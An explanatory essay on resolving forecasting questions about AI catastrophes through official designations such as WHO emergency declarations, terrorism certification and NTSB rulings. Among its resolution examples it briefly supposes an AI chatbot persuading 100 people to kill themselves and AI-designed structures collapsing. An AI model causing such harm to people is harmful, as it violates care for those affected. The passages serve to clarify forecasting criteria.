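# Using official designations to resolve forecasting questions about AI catastrophe: lessons from public health, recessions, disasters and transport accidents

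## Why AI catastrophe questions look for an official designation

A forecasting question is a request for the probability of a future event, written so that someone can later check whether the event happened. Governments, companies and researchers use the answers as a guide to risks with no long statistical record, such as harm from artificial intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median AI expert put the chance of such an event by the end of 2050 at 62%, compared with 70% for superforecasters, who have outstanding records on earlier questions, and 35% for the general public. These forecasts can't be checked unless someone decides whether a given event counts.

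For many subjects that decision is easy, because an agency publishes the answer. The forecasting platform Metaculus once asked whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021, and the official rate resolved the question. No established body does this for AI catastrophes, meaning here single events of very large harm in which an AI system is a main cause. One option is to borrow from public health, economics, disaster relief and transport safety, where recognised bodies issue official designations, which are formal public statements that an event belongs to a defined class or had a certain cause.

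### How a question gets its answer

A forecasting question has resolution criteria, the written conditions under which the answer is Yes or No. It usually also names a resolution source, the publication or body that decides the answer. The event has to happen within the event window, but the source has until the resolution deadline to rule on it, which can be much later. A careful writer also adds a fallback, a rule for what to do if the source doesn't rule, changes or closes. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* notes that without a fallback, a question ends up ambiguous if its source disappears. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers understand the question differently, one of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own.

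On Metaculus people enter probabilities and receive scores afterwards. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability given to Yes, and o is 1 if the answer was Yes and 0 if it was No. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if the question resolves Yes and 0.81 if it resolves No. The Metaculus community forecast had an average score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021, so one wrong resolution can outweigh many sound forecasts in a forecaster's average.

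In a prediction market, people trade shares in outcomes instead. On Polymarket, one of the largest, a share pays $1 if its outcome wins and nothing if it loses, so a price of 30 cents can be read as roughly a 30% chance. As *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) points out, a mistaken resolution there pays the wrong people as well as recording a wrong fact.

The platforms differ in who decides how a question resolves. At Metaculus, only the site's administrators can do so. Besides Yes and No, they can choose Ambiguous when the facts remain too uncertain, or annul the question when the facts are clear but its wording doesn't determine an answer. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the site's historical annulment rate at about 8%. On Manifold, a site that runs largely on play money, the person who wrote the question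 resolves it. Manifold's guidelines allow moderators to correct a blatant error, but a poorly argued resolution stands if it is defensible.

Polymarket has a more elaborate procedure. A proposer posts a bond, typically $750, behind an answer, and others have two hours to challenge it with a bond of the same size. A first challenge starts a new round, and a second sends the question to a vote among holders of the crypto token UMA, in which case the whole process takes four to six days. Few questions get that far. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%, but many of the questions had answers that nobody could seriously doubt. The same data contain 1,549 clarifications that question creators made to the rules, mostly after a question had gone live and before anyone had proposed an answer.

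When a dispute reaches a vote, the voters may have bet on the outcome. Barron's (2026) randomly sampled 50 Polymarket questions settled by a UMA vote and found that some voters had bets on 36 of them. In every case the vote matched the bet. This does not prove corruption, since an honest voter with a firm opinion would do the same, but a trader on the losing side cannot tell the difference. Resolution procedures also cannot fix a question whose title and criteria conflict. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* reports that traders lost money on a debt market at the exchange Kalshi for this reason.

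### Two questions about an AI disaster

In Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, traders bet on whether AI will cause a single incident that does $1 billion of damage by the end of each year up to 2030. Each death counts as $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough on their own.

The other question is one of about 30 that the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) published in *You should forecast the future of AI*, hoping that people with confident opinions about AI would commit to refutable predictions. A Manifold user copied it as Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*. The question is how many thousand deaths, or how many billion dollars of damage, an AI system will be the "primary cause" of within a three-day period by 2027.

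Both questions, though they look precise, require someone to judge how large the harm was, whether it was one event, whether the system was the right kind of AI, and whether the AI caused the harm.

Measuring the size of a catastrophe is partly a matter of counting, but the question writer must also decide how many dollars of damage equal one death. Carlini's scale treats a thousand deaths as equal to $1 billion, or $1 million a death, which is a tenth of the Manifold figure. A crash that killed 100 people would therefore meet the Manifold threshold but register as only 0.1 on Carlini's scale. Other thresholds differ even more. The Forecasting Research Institute pairs 50 deaths with $100 billion, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* pairs a million deaths with the same sum. The writer must also decide which losses to count. The Manifold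 question generally leaves out swings in share prices, but Carlini's wording has no such exclusion. This difference could matter a great deal, since the sudden popularity of a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek took around $1 trillion off the value of technology stocks in January 2025.

The Manifold question rules out adding up separate incidents, but its qualifying examples include a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves. Those deaths might well be spread over months and several countries, so deciding whether they form a single event means judging the chatbot's role as well as the deaths themselves. Carlini replaces the word "event" with a three-day window, which is easier to apply and gives different results. Deaths for which self-driving cars are at fault count together if they fall within the three days, even if the crashes are unrelated. If a badly designed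 drug killed people slowly over a year, most of the deaths would not count.

The Manifold question requires a "sufficiently advanced" model and excludes ordinary software bugs and narrow tools such as speech recognition. An AI-controlled aircraft counts, while a driving system that can only drive may or may not count. Carlini's own page defines an AI system broadly, as one that can do anything provided it gets no human input, and explicitly includes language models with internet access. The Manifold copy omits this definition.

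Cause is the hardest of the four. The Manifold question requires that the incident follow directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output, and that it would not have happened without the AI. Lawyers call the second requirement a "but-for" test, and it is loose because most disasters have many such causes. The question's creator has had to clarify that an event qualifies if a person tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the planning to it, but not if the AI serves only as a research assistant. Deepfakes and similar campaigns count if the AI largely leads them, but not if it is merely a tool. The creator intends to cancel the question if a case falls in between.

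Carlini asks instead who is legally or morally at fault. If an AI designs a bridge, no human reviews the design and the bridge falls, the AI is to blame. If an engineer who knows that the AI makes mistakes reviews and approves the design, the engineer is to blame. The answer would depend on that approval even if the flaw and the death toll were the same. The Manifold list, by contrast, includes the collapse of a building that an AI designed and does not mention review. Courts also assign legal fault to people and companies, so someone would still have to interpret a judgment against a system's developer to answer Carlini's question.

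### What an outside ruling buys and what it costs

On Manifold, one person makes all these judgments. The creator of the $1 billion question has promised not to bet on it and has asked readers to help draw the line on deepfakes. An individual can do little more than that, but it would not be enough for a contested disaster with large sums at stake.

Question writers look for an official designation because an official body can do work that no forecasting site has the staff to do. Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, though it makes exceptions for important ones. Finding out why a power grid failed takes investigators months, and they need access to records that the companies involved may not want to release. Officials are also less likely than token holders to have a bet on the result. US regulators' expectations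 also favor such sources. According to the trade outlet InGame, staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission said in March 2026 that they expect exchanges, in certain contract filings, to identify the data source that will settle the contract and assess its reliability, objectivity and resistance to manipulation. The main alternative is a panel of judges. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) uses one, which it calls a "resolution council", for many of its questions.

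The tradeoff is that using a designation changes the question. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* distinguishes between forecasting a source and forecasting the "true answer". Forecasting when the World Health Organization would announce the end of the COVID-19 pandemic is forecasting a source. People who ask about an AI catastrophe mostly want the true answer, for which a designation is only a proxy. Forecasters then have to predict both the disaster and what the institution will do, including whether its officials will be willing to use the designation.

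Metaculus advises against questions that depend on somebody making a particular statement, since people under pressure retreat into vaguer language. One of its examples of a poor question is whether any US federal body would conclude that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Hubei. Officials deciding whether a company's AI caused a disaster would face much the same pressure, and may well avoid saying so plainly. But Metaculus makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms. This is the best argument for an official designation over a looser test such as "the government blames AI", because a declaration under a statute either exists or does not.

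A formal government act can still fail to meet a question's criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a major government would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

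A source may also fail to publish the data needed to resolve a question. When an expert checked 100 machine-written questions for Bosse and colleagues, three needed to be annulled because data were missing. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of the figures, and in the other two, the permitted sources had never published them. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration would stop updating its count of billion-dollar disasters, which went back to 1980, according to LAist. Metaculus tries to replace a defunct source with a functional equivalent, but there may be no equivalent for a ruling that only one body has the authority to make.

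### What a designation can settle

A designation may establish that a certain kind of event occurred, when it occurred, or what caused it. A question about an AI catastrophe needs all three, because the harm must be large enough, fall within the event window, and be traced to an AI system. Tracing the harm to an AI system requires a finding of attribution, which a count of deaths or dollars cannot provide.

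Four established designations each cover part of this ground. Nobody created any of them to settle bets or forecasts.

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) when an outbreak threatens to spread between countries and may require a coordinated response. The declaration is meant to alert governments and recommend measures to them. Forecasters already use these declarations. Metaculus resolved a question about the next PHEIC to July 23, 2022, when the WHO declared one.

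In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, uses data on employment, income, spending and production to decide in which months recessions begin and end. The committee aims to produce a consistent history of the business cycle, and it does not rule on why the economy shrank.

The US president declares a major disaster under the Stafford Act, usually after a state governor asks for help that the state cannot provide itself. The declaration makes federal aid available.

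The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. Its members adopt a formal statement of probable cause to help prevent future accidents, and they leave legal liability to the courts. Of the four designations, this is the only one that is mainly about what caused an event.

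## How to test a designation before relying on it

A designation is a good resolution source if the responsible body is likely to issue it before the resolution deadline when the event happens, and unlikely to issue it when the event doesn't happen. A question writer can learn much of this in advance from the law behind the designation and from its past use. The checks below are listed in the order to make them, because failing an early one can make the rest unnecessary.

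1. Does the designation's legal meaning match the event?
2. Must someone request it?
3. Who decides, and can that person refuse?
4. How long does it take?
5. Can anyone revise it or appeal against it?
6. Does the body publish it in one place where anyone can find it?
7. Will the body still exist at the resolution deadline, with the same power?
8. What does the body gain or lose by designating?

### A trial run on terrorism certification

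The US government's certification of terrorist attacks shows what these checks can find. Insurers generally stopped covering terrorism after September 11, 2001, so Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002. Under the act, the government shares insurers' losses from an attack if the Secretary of the Treasury certifies it as an act of terrorism. A forecasting question about whether terrorists will attack the United States next year might use this certification as its resolution source.

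The legal meaning of "act of terrorism" is narrower than the ordinary one. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), the act must be part of an effort to coerce the US population or government, and it must cause at least $5 million of losses in the types of insurance the law covers. The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 caused $2.1 million of such losses, and Treasury never certified it, so the question would have resolved No for an attack that insurers clearly regarded as terrorism. An accident in which an AI system killed thousands of people would not qualify either, because nobody would have been trying to coerce anyone. Using the statutory phrase in the question doesn't help, because in the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), an "act of terrorism" means one that the Secretary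 has certified.

The US Treasury starts its own reviews, but Britain's finance ministry rules on an attack only after Pool Re, the insurer that runs the British program, requests a formal review. When a designation requires a request, forecasters also have to predict whether those entitled to make one will see any advantage in doing so.

In the US, the Treasury Secretary decides whether to certify an attack as an act of terrorism, and must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. Treasury can decide against certification without announcing it, by ending an internal review that it never disclosed. It did this after the Boston bombing, and some insurers could not tell whether the losses had been too small or the attackers' intent had not met the criteria.

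A body may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to whether the event happened. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a contract on the exchange Tradesports about a North Korean missile test, which named the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation. North Korea launched the missile. The exchange repeatedly asked the department to confirm the launch, but the department regarded the details as a matter of national intelligence and would not comment, so the contract resolved No.

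A writer should look for a time limit on the designation and check what event starts it. Treasury has no deadline for opening a review, though it must publish a notice within 30 days of opening one. Seven of the nine public comments it received on the process recommended a timeline, but it declined to set one because it wanted time to gather information. The British ministry has 21 days from Pool Re's request. The limit was 10 days until 2015, when the government extended it to give the police longer to establish whether an event was terrorism. Announced plans are a poor substitute for a time limit. Bosse and colleagues found that when a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always No.

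If the body can revise its designation, or a court can overturn it, the question writer has to choose which version counts. Using the first announcement resolves the question sooner but keeps any mistake in it. Using the version in force at the resolution deadline allows for corrections, but forecasters wait longer for an answer and traders' money stays tied up.

Treasury must publish a certification decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, within five business days, so a Yes would be easy to find. Proving a No can be harder, particularly for official acts that no newspaper would report. Bosse and colleagues generated a question about whether the US would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The AI agents that resolved it got it wrong because they took a lack of search results to mean that officials had added no names. A complete public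 register avoids this problem, since a missing entry means the answer is No.

The power to certify also has an end date. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* notes that the program expires on December 31, 2027, so a question about 2028 depends on Congress renewing it. The House voted 373 to 15 to do so on June 29, 2026, but the Senate had yet to pass its own version. Renewal can also change the designation. The House bill would require Treasury to give public notice that it has begun certification, and the American Public Power Association, a utilities group that supports the bill, reports that the House loosened the timeline at Treasury's request.

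Finally, certification can be expensive for the government that grants it. Once insured losses from certified attacks pass $200 million in a year, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible. The law lets it recover some of this later through surcharges on policyholders, but Treasury still has a reason to hesitate after a large attack. Certification would also hurt businesses that declined terrorism cover, because insurers would not have to pay their claims. A body whose budget or authority grew with each designation would instead be tempted to designate too freely.

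### What a forecast of a designation is worth

Three numbers capture most of what these checks are looking for. Coverage, or s, is the probability that the body ever makes the designation, given that the event has happened. The second number, t, is the chance that the designation comes before the resolution deadline, given that the body makes it at all. The third, f, is the probability of a false designation, which means that the body makes the designation by the deadline although the event has not happened. If P(E) is the probability that the event happens within the event window, the probability that the question resolves Yes is:

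P(Yes) = P(E)·s·t + (1 − P(E))·f

The first part covers cases where the event happens and the body designates it in time. The second covers cases where the event doesn't happen but the body designates something anyway.

All the inputs that follow are illustrative and do not describe any real body. Let P(E) be 10%, s 0.5, t 0.6 and f 0.01. Then:

P(Yes) = 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.030 + 0.009 = 3.9%

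A perfectly informed forecaster would therefore answer 3.9% when the probability of the catastrophe is 10%. A reader who took the forecast as that probability would underestimate the danger by more than half.

The same numbers determine how much to believe a resolution. Of the 3.9% chance of a Yes, 3.0 points come from real events, so after a Yes the event is about 77% likely to have happened (0.030 ÷ 0.039). Of the 96.1% chance of a No, 7 points come from real events that the body missed or reached too late, so after a No there is still about a 7% chance that the event happened (0.070 ÷ 0.961), only slightly below the original 10%.

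These two results correspond to the predictive values of a diagnostic test. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formulas. Predictive values depend heavily on how common the condition is. If P(E) were 1% instead of 10%, with the same body and the same f, a Yes would mean only a 23% chance that the event had happened. For rare catastrophes, even a small rate of false designations can produce most of the Yes resolutions.

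To get from a forecast back to the risk itself, the formula can run in reverse:

P(E) = (P(Yes) − f) ÷ (s·t − f)

Recovering the original 10% from a forecast of 3.9% requires knowing s, t and f. The table varies s and f while keeping the forecast at 3.9% and t at 0.6.

| Coverage (s) | P(E) if f = 0 | P(E) if f = 0.01 | P(E) if f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 26% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 10% | 7% |
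| 0.8 | 8% | 6% | 4% |

With f fixed at 0.01, the risk could be anywhere from 6% to 26% because coverage is uncertain. If f is uncertain too, the same forecast is consistent with a risk of 4% or 33%.

Since 1978, epidemiologists have used this reverse formula, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how many people have a disease from how many test positive. A test's sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, corresponds to s·t, and its false positive rate corresponds to f. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study of the test had found a sensitivity of about 94% and a false positive rate of about 3%. After correction, the estimate fell to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7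 percentage points, so the true figure could have been close to zero, even though the test was far more reliable than most designations are likely to be.

Treating the error rates as known makes the answer look more precise than it is. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) examines a Spanish survey of 61,075 people, about 5% of whom tested positive for past COVID-19 infection. The test's false positive rate could have been anything from zero to 3.5%. With the study's central figure for sensitivity, the formula implies that about 6% of people had caught the virus if that rate was zero, and about 2% if it was 3.5%. A larger survey wouldn't have narrowed this gap. Similarly, adding more forecasters can't make up for ignorance about the body that will make the designation.

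The formula can also give impossible answers, which are useful warnings. A forecast of 0.5% with an f of 1% implies a negative risk. If s is 0.2 and t is 0.6, any forecast above 12% implies a risk above 100%. Either result means that the forecasters disagree with whoever supplied the inputs or are answering a different question.

The correction makes sense only if forecasters are predicting the designation, and many may be predicting the event. In the North Korean case, *Types of specification problems in forecasting* suggests that traders had assumed a launch would be confirmed. Their prices were therefore already close to the probability of a launch, and correcting them for low coverage would have overstated that probability. Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer unless its author specifically stresses otherwise, so a writer who wants the designation to decide the question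 has to say so explicitly.

### Finding the three numbers

Past cases give rough values for a body with a long record. To estimate coverage, a researcher lists past events that fit the question's definition and counts how many the body designated. The list must not be drawn from the body's own records, because those omit the events it ignored. The gaps between events and rulings give the distribution of lags, and designations without a matching event give f. Both t and f then need adjusting to the question being forecast.

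The value of t depends heavily on the gap between the end of the event window and the resolution deadline. Suppose a body always takes a year to rule, and an event is equally likely on any day of a two-year window. If the deadline is the last day of the window, the body can rule in time only on events from the first year, so t is 0.5. Setting the deadline a year later raises t to 1. The value of f depends on how long the whole question runs. A 1% chance of a false designation each year grows to almost 10% over ten years.

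Prices may offer another way to estimate t. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, studied groups of Polymarket contracts that ask the same question with different deadlines. A week before the US strike on Iran on February 28, 2026, the contract for a strike by that date traded at 20 cents and the contract for a strike by December 31 at 75 cents. The ratio implies that traders saw about a 27% chance that a strike, if it came that year, would come by the end of February. A platform could list a designation question the same way, with a fixed event window and several resolution deadlines. As long as false designations were rare, the ratio of the prices would show how quickly traders expected the body to act. The estimate would be rough, because Fan and colleagues found that only about an eighth of the information in such prices concerned when an event would happen, and the rest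 concerned whether it would. Platform records can't yet make up for this. Nechepurenko traced the stages of Polymarket's own resolution procedure in detail, but had no comparable measurements of when outside sources published.

A new body has no past cases, and a handful would not narrow the estimate of its coverage much. Bosse and colleagues estimated their error rates by first assuming that every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely. On the same assumption, if a body had designated three out of three qualifying events, the 95% interval for its coverage would run from 40% to 99%. With no cases, the interval would run from 2.5% to 97.5%, which is wider than the range of 0.2 to 0.8 in the table.

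A designation can exist for years without building a record. By February 2020, more than 17 years after the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) became law, Treasury had not certified any act of terrorism under it. That could mean that no attack had qualified or that officials were reluctant to certify one, and a forecaster would draw very different conclusions from these two explanations. A long record may also cover the wrong kind of event. Edwards and colleagues stress that error rates measured in one setting have to carry over to the setting where researchers use them. A body with decades of rulings on storms or outbreaks has no record on disasters in which AI is a main cause, and its officials could be slower or more cautious when they first rule on one.

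Where there is no good record, Edwards and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values and discarding any combination inconsistent with the observed figure. For a designation, this means publishing the forecast with a range for P(E) and stating the assumed values of s, t and f so that others can replace them.

### Using a measured threshold instead

A question can instead be resolved using a number, such as deaths, dollars of damage or a fall in economic output. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend numerical data that a reliable public source publishes regularly. Nobody has to request a death toll or be willing to use a politically awkward word, and if a series has a long history, forecasters can see how often it has crossed the threshold before.

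Questions settled by a number also seem to be disputed less often. In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) analysed 802,863 Polymarket contracts, roughly two-thirds of which had dispute records. Where records existed, traders disputed the outcome of 0.08% of contracts that settle on an automatic price feed, 1.01% of those with no identifiable source, and 1.64% of those on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a particular word. After adjustment for topic and date, the odds of a dispute were about five times as high for contracts with no identifiable source as for those with an automatic feed.

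People may choose numerical sources for subjects that are already easy to settle, so this evidence does not prove that switching to a number prevents disputes. Contracts that relied on a sports official had a dispute rate of only 0.15%, so the evidence does not count against official rulings in general either. That low rate suggests that people readily accept an official's decision when it is clear who makes it and where to find it.

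The main drawback of a threshold is that it doesn't identify the cause. Suppose we want to forecast an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10,000 people, but the question asks only whether any single event will kill that many. The count would catch nearly every case, so let s·t be 0.95. But earthquakes and storms can kill 10,000 people too, so let f be 0.30. These inputs are again illustrative. With P(E) at 10%, the question has a 36.5% chance of resolving Yes. A Yes would be weaker confirmation than the designation in the earlier example, leaving a 26% chance that an AI catastrophe has happened, compared with 77%. A No would be much better at ruling one out, leaving a chance below 1%, compared with 7%.

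A writer can lower f by counting only deaths that AI caused, but someone has to decide which deaths those are. Metaculus recommends a test, named after the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which the writer asks whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively how the question will resolve. One of its examples of a question that does poorly on this test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. A question about deaths "caused by AI" would do similarly poorly, because seeing every detail of a disaster does not settle which of its many causes was the main one. Metaculus suggests replacing such a question with several narrower ones. That works for a general trend, such as the decline of a great power, but it divides forecasters' attention, and it would still leave the cause of the deaths unsettled.

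Someone still has to publish a number, so most of the eight checks apply to numbers too. Early estimates of deaths and damage change, so the question writer must choose which estimate counts. People can also manipulate some numbers. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, cites evidence that traders deliberately moved the price of Bitcoin just before short-term contracts on it settled. The feed accurately reported the distorted price. Few people could alter a national death toll to win a bet, but measures that include falls in share prices would be easier to influence.

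Terrorism certification combines a legal definition of the kind of event with a dollar threshold for its size. The Boston bombing did not meet the threshold, which counted only losses under certain kinds of commercial insurance and so was a poor measure of the attack's seriousness. A question writer who combines a threshold with a designation should therefore choose a number that measures the harm people are worried about, and leave only the finding of cause to the official.

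## WHO health emergencies: a clear announcement that rests on one official's judgment

The World Health Organization (WHO) has declared nine public health emergencies of international concern (PHEICs) since 2009. A declaration is easy to recognise because WHO publishes a dated statement containing the legal term. It is harder to predict because the decision belongs to the Director-General, who has acted within days on some outbreaks and waited almost a year on another.

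### From a local outbreak to a declaration

The procedure comes from the International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007 and bind 196 states. Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Statuut van de Wereldgezondheidsorganisatie*, a Dutch government publication, prints the latest amendments in English.

The process normally starts in the country where people are falling ill. Its health officials ask whether the event is unusual, whether it seriously affects public health, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to travel restrictions. Carmen Dolea of WHO explains in the podcast episode *Public Health Emergency of International Concern* that if at least two of the answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. WHO can also ask a government to verify a report from another source, and the government then has 24 hours to send a first reply. WHO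 generally keeps what governments tell it confidential until the Director-General declares an emergency or WHO confirms international spread, so forecasters may not see some of the evidence.

Under Article 1, a PHEIC must be an extraordinary event that threatens to spread disease between countries and may need a coordinated response. The definition contains no minimum number of cases or deaths. It covers disease "irrespective of origin or source", so an outbreak of a virus that someone designed with an AI system could qualify, but the Director-General would not have to mention the AI. If an AI system brought down a power grid and thousands of people died, the event would not qualify unless disease then threatened to spread across borders.

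Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider five factors: information from the affected country, the results of the four-question test, the advice of an Emergency Committee, the scientific evidence, and the risk of harm to health, international spread and disruption to traffic. The Director-General selects the committee's experts for each event. WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024* lists 16 members, most of them researchers or current and former health officials. The regulations assign no weights to the five factors, and the committee's advice is not binding.

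The Director-General must also consult the affected country. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours on whether the event is a PHEIC, the question goes to the committee, but the Director-General still makes the final decision.

After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to governments on measures such as testing, isolating patients and screening travellers. These expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, so the committee meets regularly throughout the emergency. The Director-General also decides when the emergency ends, after hearing from the committee again.

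### The new "pandemic emergency" tier

In June 2024, WHO's member states agreed to add a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency. The change took effect on September 19, 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC in which a communicable disease meets four more conditions. The disease must be spreading widely to and within multiple states, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require a rapid international response involving the whole of government and society.

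A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three conditions, so the Director-General could declare a pandemic emergency before a pandemic had begun, and might do so in the hope of preventing one. A forecasting question that used the declaration as proof of a pandemic would then resolve yes even if the warning had prevented one.

The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, as did Italy and Israel. The US health department argues in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (HHS, 2025) that the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. The amended text does not support this, because it defines WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. A rejection does not prevent the Director-General from declaring a pandemic emergency, so it makes little difference to a question about whether WHO will declare one.

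### Nine declarations and how long they took

The lag depends heavily on the starting date. For each outbreak, the table counts from an early public report or official notification, or the nearest available equivalent.

| Emergency | Starting point | Declared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 12, 2009: Mexico reports a respiratory outbreak | April 25, 2009 | 13 days |
| Polio | None: the virus had circulated for decades | May 5, 2014 | n/a |
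| Ebola in West Africa | March 23, 2014: WHO announces Guinea's outbreak | August 8, 2014 | 138 days |
| Zika and related birth defects | October 30, 2015: Brazil reports a rise in microcephaly | February 1, 2016 | 94 days |
| Ebola in Kivu and Ituri | August 1, 2018: Congo declares an outbreak | July 17, 2019 | 350 days |
| COVID-19 | December 31, 2019: WHO learns of pneumonia cases in Wuhan | January 30, 2020 | 30 days |
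| Mpox (first emergency) | May 13, 2022: Britain reports a household cluster | July 23, 2022 | 71 days |
| Mpox (second emergency) | November 23, 2023: WHO issues a notice on cases in Congo | August 14, 2024 | 265 days |
| Bundibugyo Ebola | May 15, 2026: Uganda reports a confirmed case | May 17, 2026 | 2 days |

The median lag, excluding polio, is about 12 weeks. WHO declared six of the other eight emergencies within six months of the starting point and all eight within a year. A question writer who wants to catch slow declarations should therefore set the resolution deadline about a year after the event window ends.

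Other starting points would give different lags. Counting from May 2015, when Brazil confirmed that the Zika virus was circulating, would raise the Zika lag from 94 days to about 270. The two-day lag for Bundibugyo Ebola is short partly because doctors recognised the outbreak late.

The record of nine cases is also narrower than it seems, because only two people made the decisions. Margaret Chan declared the first four emergencies, and her successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the other five.

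### The outbreaks WHO declined to declare

WHO's longest series of refusals to declare an emergency concerned Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that kills about a third of people known to have caught it. The Emergency Committee met ten times about MERS between 2013 and 2015, once during a South Korean outbreak that infected 186 people. Each time it advised against a declaration, mainly because the virus was not spreading steadily from person to person outside hospitals. WHO also declined to declare an emergency over yellow fever in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in 2016.

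The Ebola outbreak in the DRC's Kivu and Ituri provinces is more troubling for a forecaster, because WHO followed its committee's advice not to declare an emergency three times, in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. By the June meeting, the virus had killed more than 1,400 people and had spread to Uganda. The acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said afterwards that a declaration would gain nothing and might do a great deal of harm. Members worried that other countries would close their borders and cut off trade, which would hurt the DRC's economy and the response to the outbreak. In July, after a case in Goma, the committee changed its advice and Tedros declared an emergency.

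The definition of a PHEIC does not mention the consequences of declaring one, but those consequences clearly influenced the committee. A forecaster who had checked only whether the outbreak was extraordinary, likely to spread and in need of a coordinated response could reasonably have expected a declaration nine months before it came.

From 2009 to 2024, WHO convened committees on 11 outbreaks and eventually declared emergencies over eight of them. That rate of 73% overstates coverage because it leaves out outbreaks that never reached a committee, such as the cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in 2010, killed almost 10,000 people and spread to neighbouring countries.

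### The split committee of July 2022

In May 2022, mpox, a viral disease then called monkeypox, began spreading in countries where it had rarely appeared before. Most committee members opposed declaring an emergency when they first met in June, and Tedros followed their advice. When they met again on July 21, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it, but Tedros declared an emergency two days later.

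The opponents pointed out that the disease was rarely severe, with only five reported deaths among more than 16,000 cases. They also noted that it was spreading mainly among men who have sex with men, whom a declaration might stigmatise. Supporters expected the outbreak to grow and saw a chance to stop the virus from establishing itself in new places. Tedros said that the virus had spread rapidly around the world in ways that scientists did not understand well enough.

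No Director-General had previously declared an emergency when most of the committee opposed it. Someone who predicted the committee's split exactly, but assumed that Tedros would follow the majority as he had in June, would have confidently predicted the wrong outcome.

### Bundibugyo Ebola in 2026

Four years later, Tedros declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in Ituri, where fighting had displaced more than 100,000 people, without waiting for a committee. The outbreak involved Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks, which had no approved vaccine or treatment. Anderson (2026), in the Health Policy Watch article *WHO*, explains that doctors were slow to recognise it because the early symptoms resembled malaria and typhoid, the usual Ebola test was designed for the more common Zaire strain, and samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to the only laboratory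 in the country that could identify the virus. A WHO specialist estimated that the outbreak had probably started a couple of months earlier.

By May 16, the DRC had reported eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Uganda had confirmed two cases in its capital, Kampala, both among travellers from the DRC with no apparent link to each other. Tedros consulted the health ministers of both countries and declared a PHEIC on May 17.

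WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) sets out the Director-General's reasons under each part of the definition. The virus had already crossed a border, neighbouring countries were at high risk, and controlling it would need international coordination. The argument that the event was extraordinary relied heavily on what officials did not yet know. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and clusters of unexplained deaths were appearing across Ituri, which pointed to a much larger outbreak than the confirmed cases showed. The outbreak would not have met a threshold of even 20 confirmed cases that day.

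The statement originally listed a confirmed case in the DRC's capital, Kinshasa. WHO corrected it the same day, after a second test came back negative. The declaration stood, but a question about whether Ebola had reached Kinshasa could have resolved the wrong way if someone had settled it within hours.

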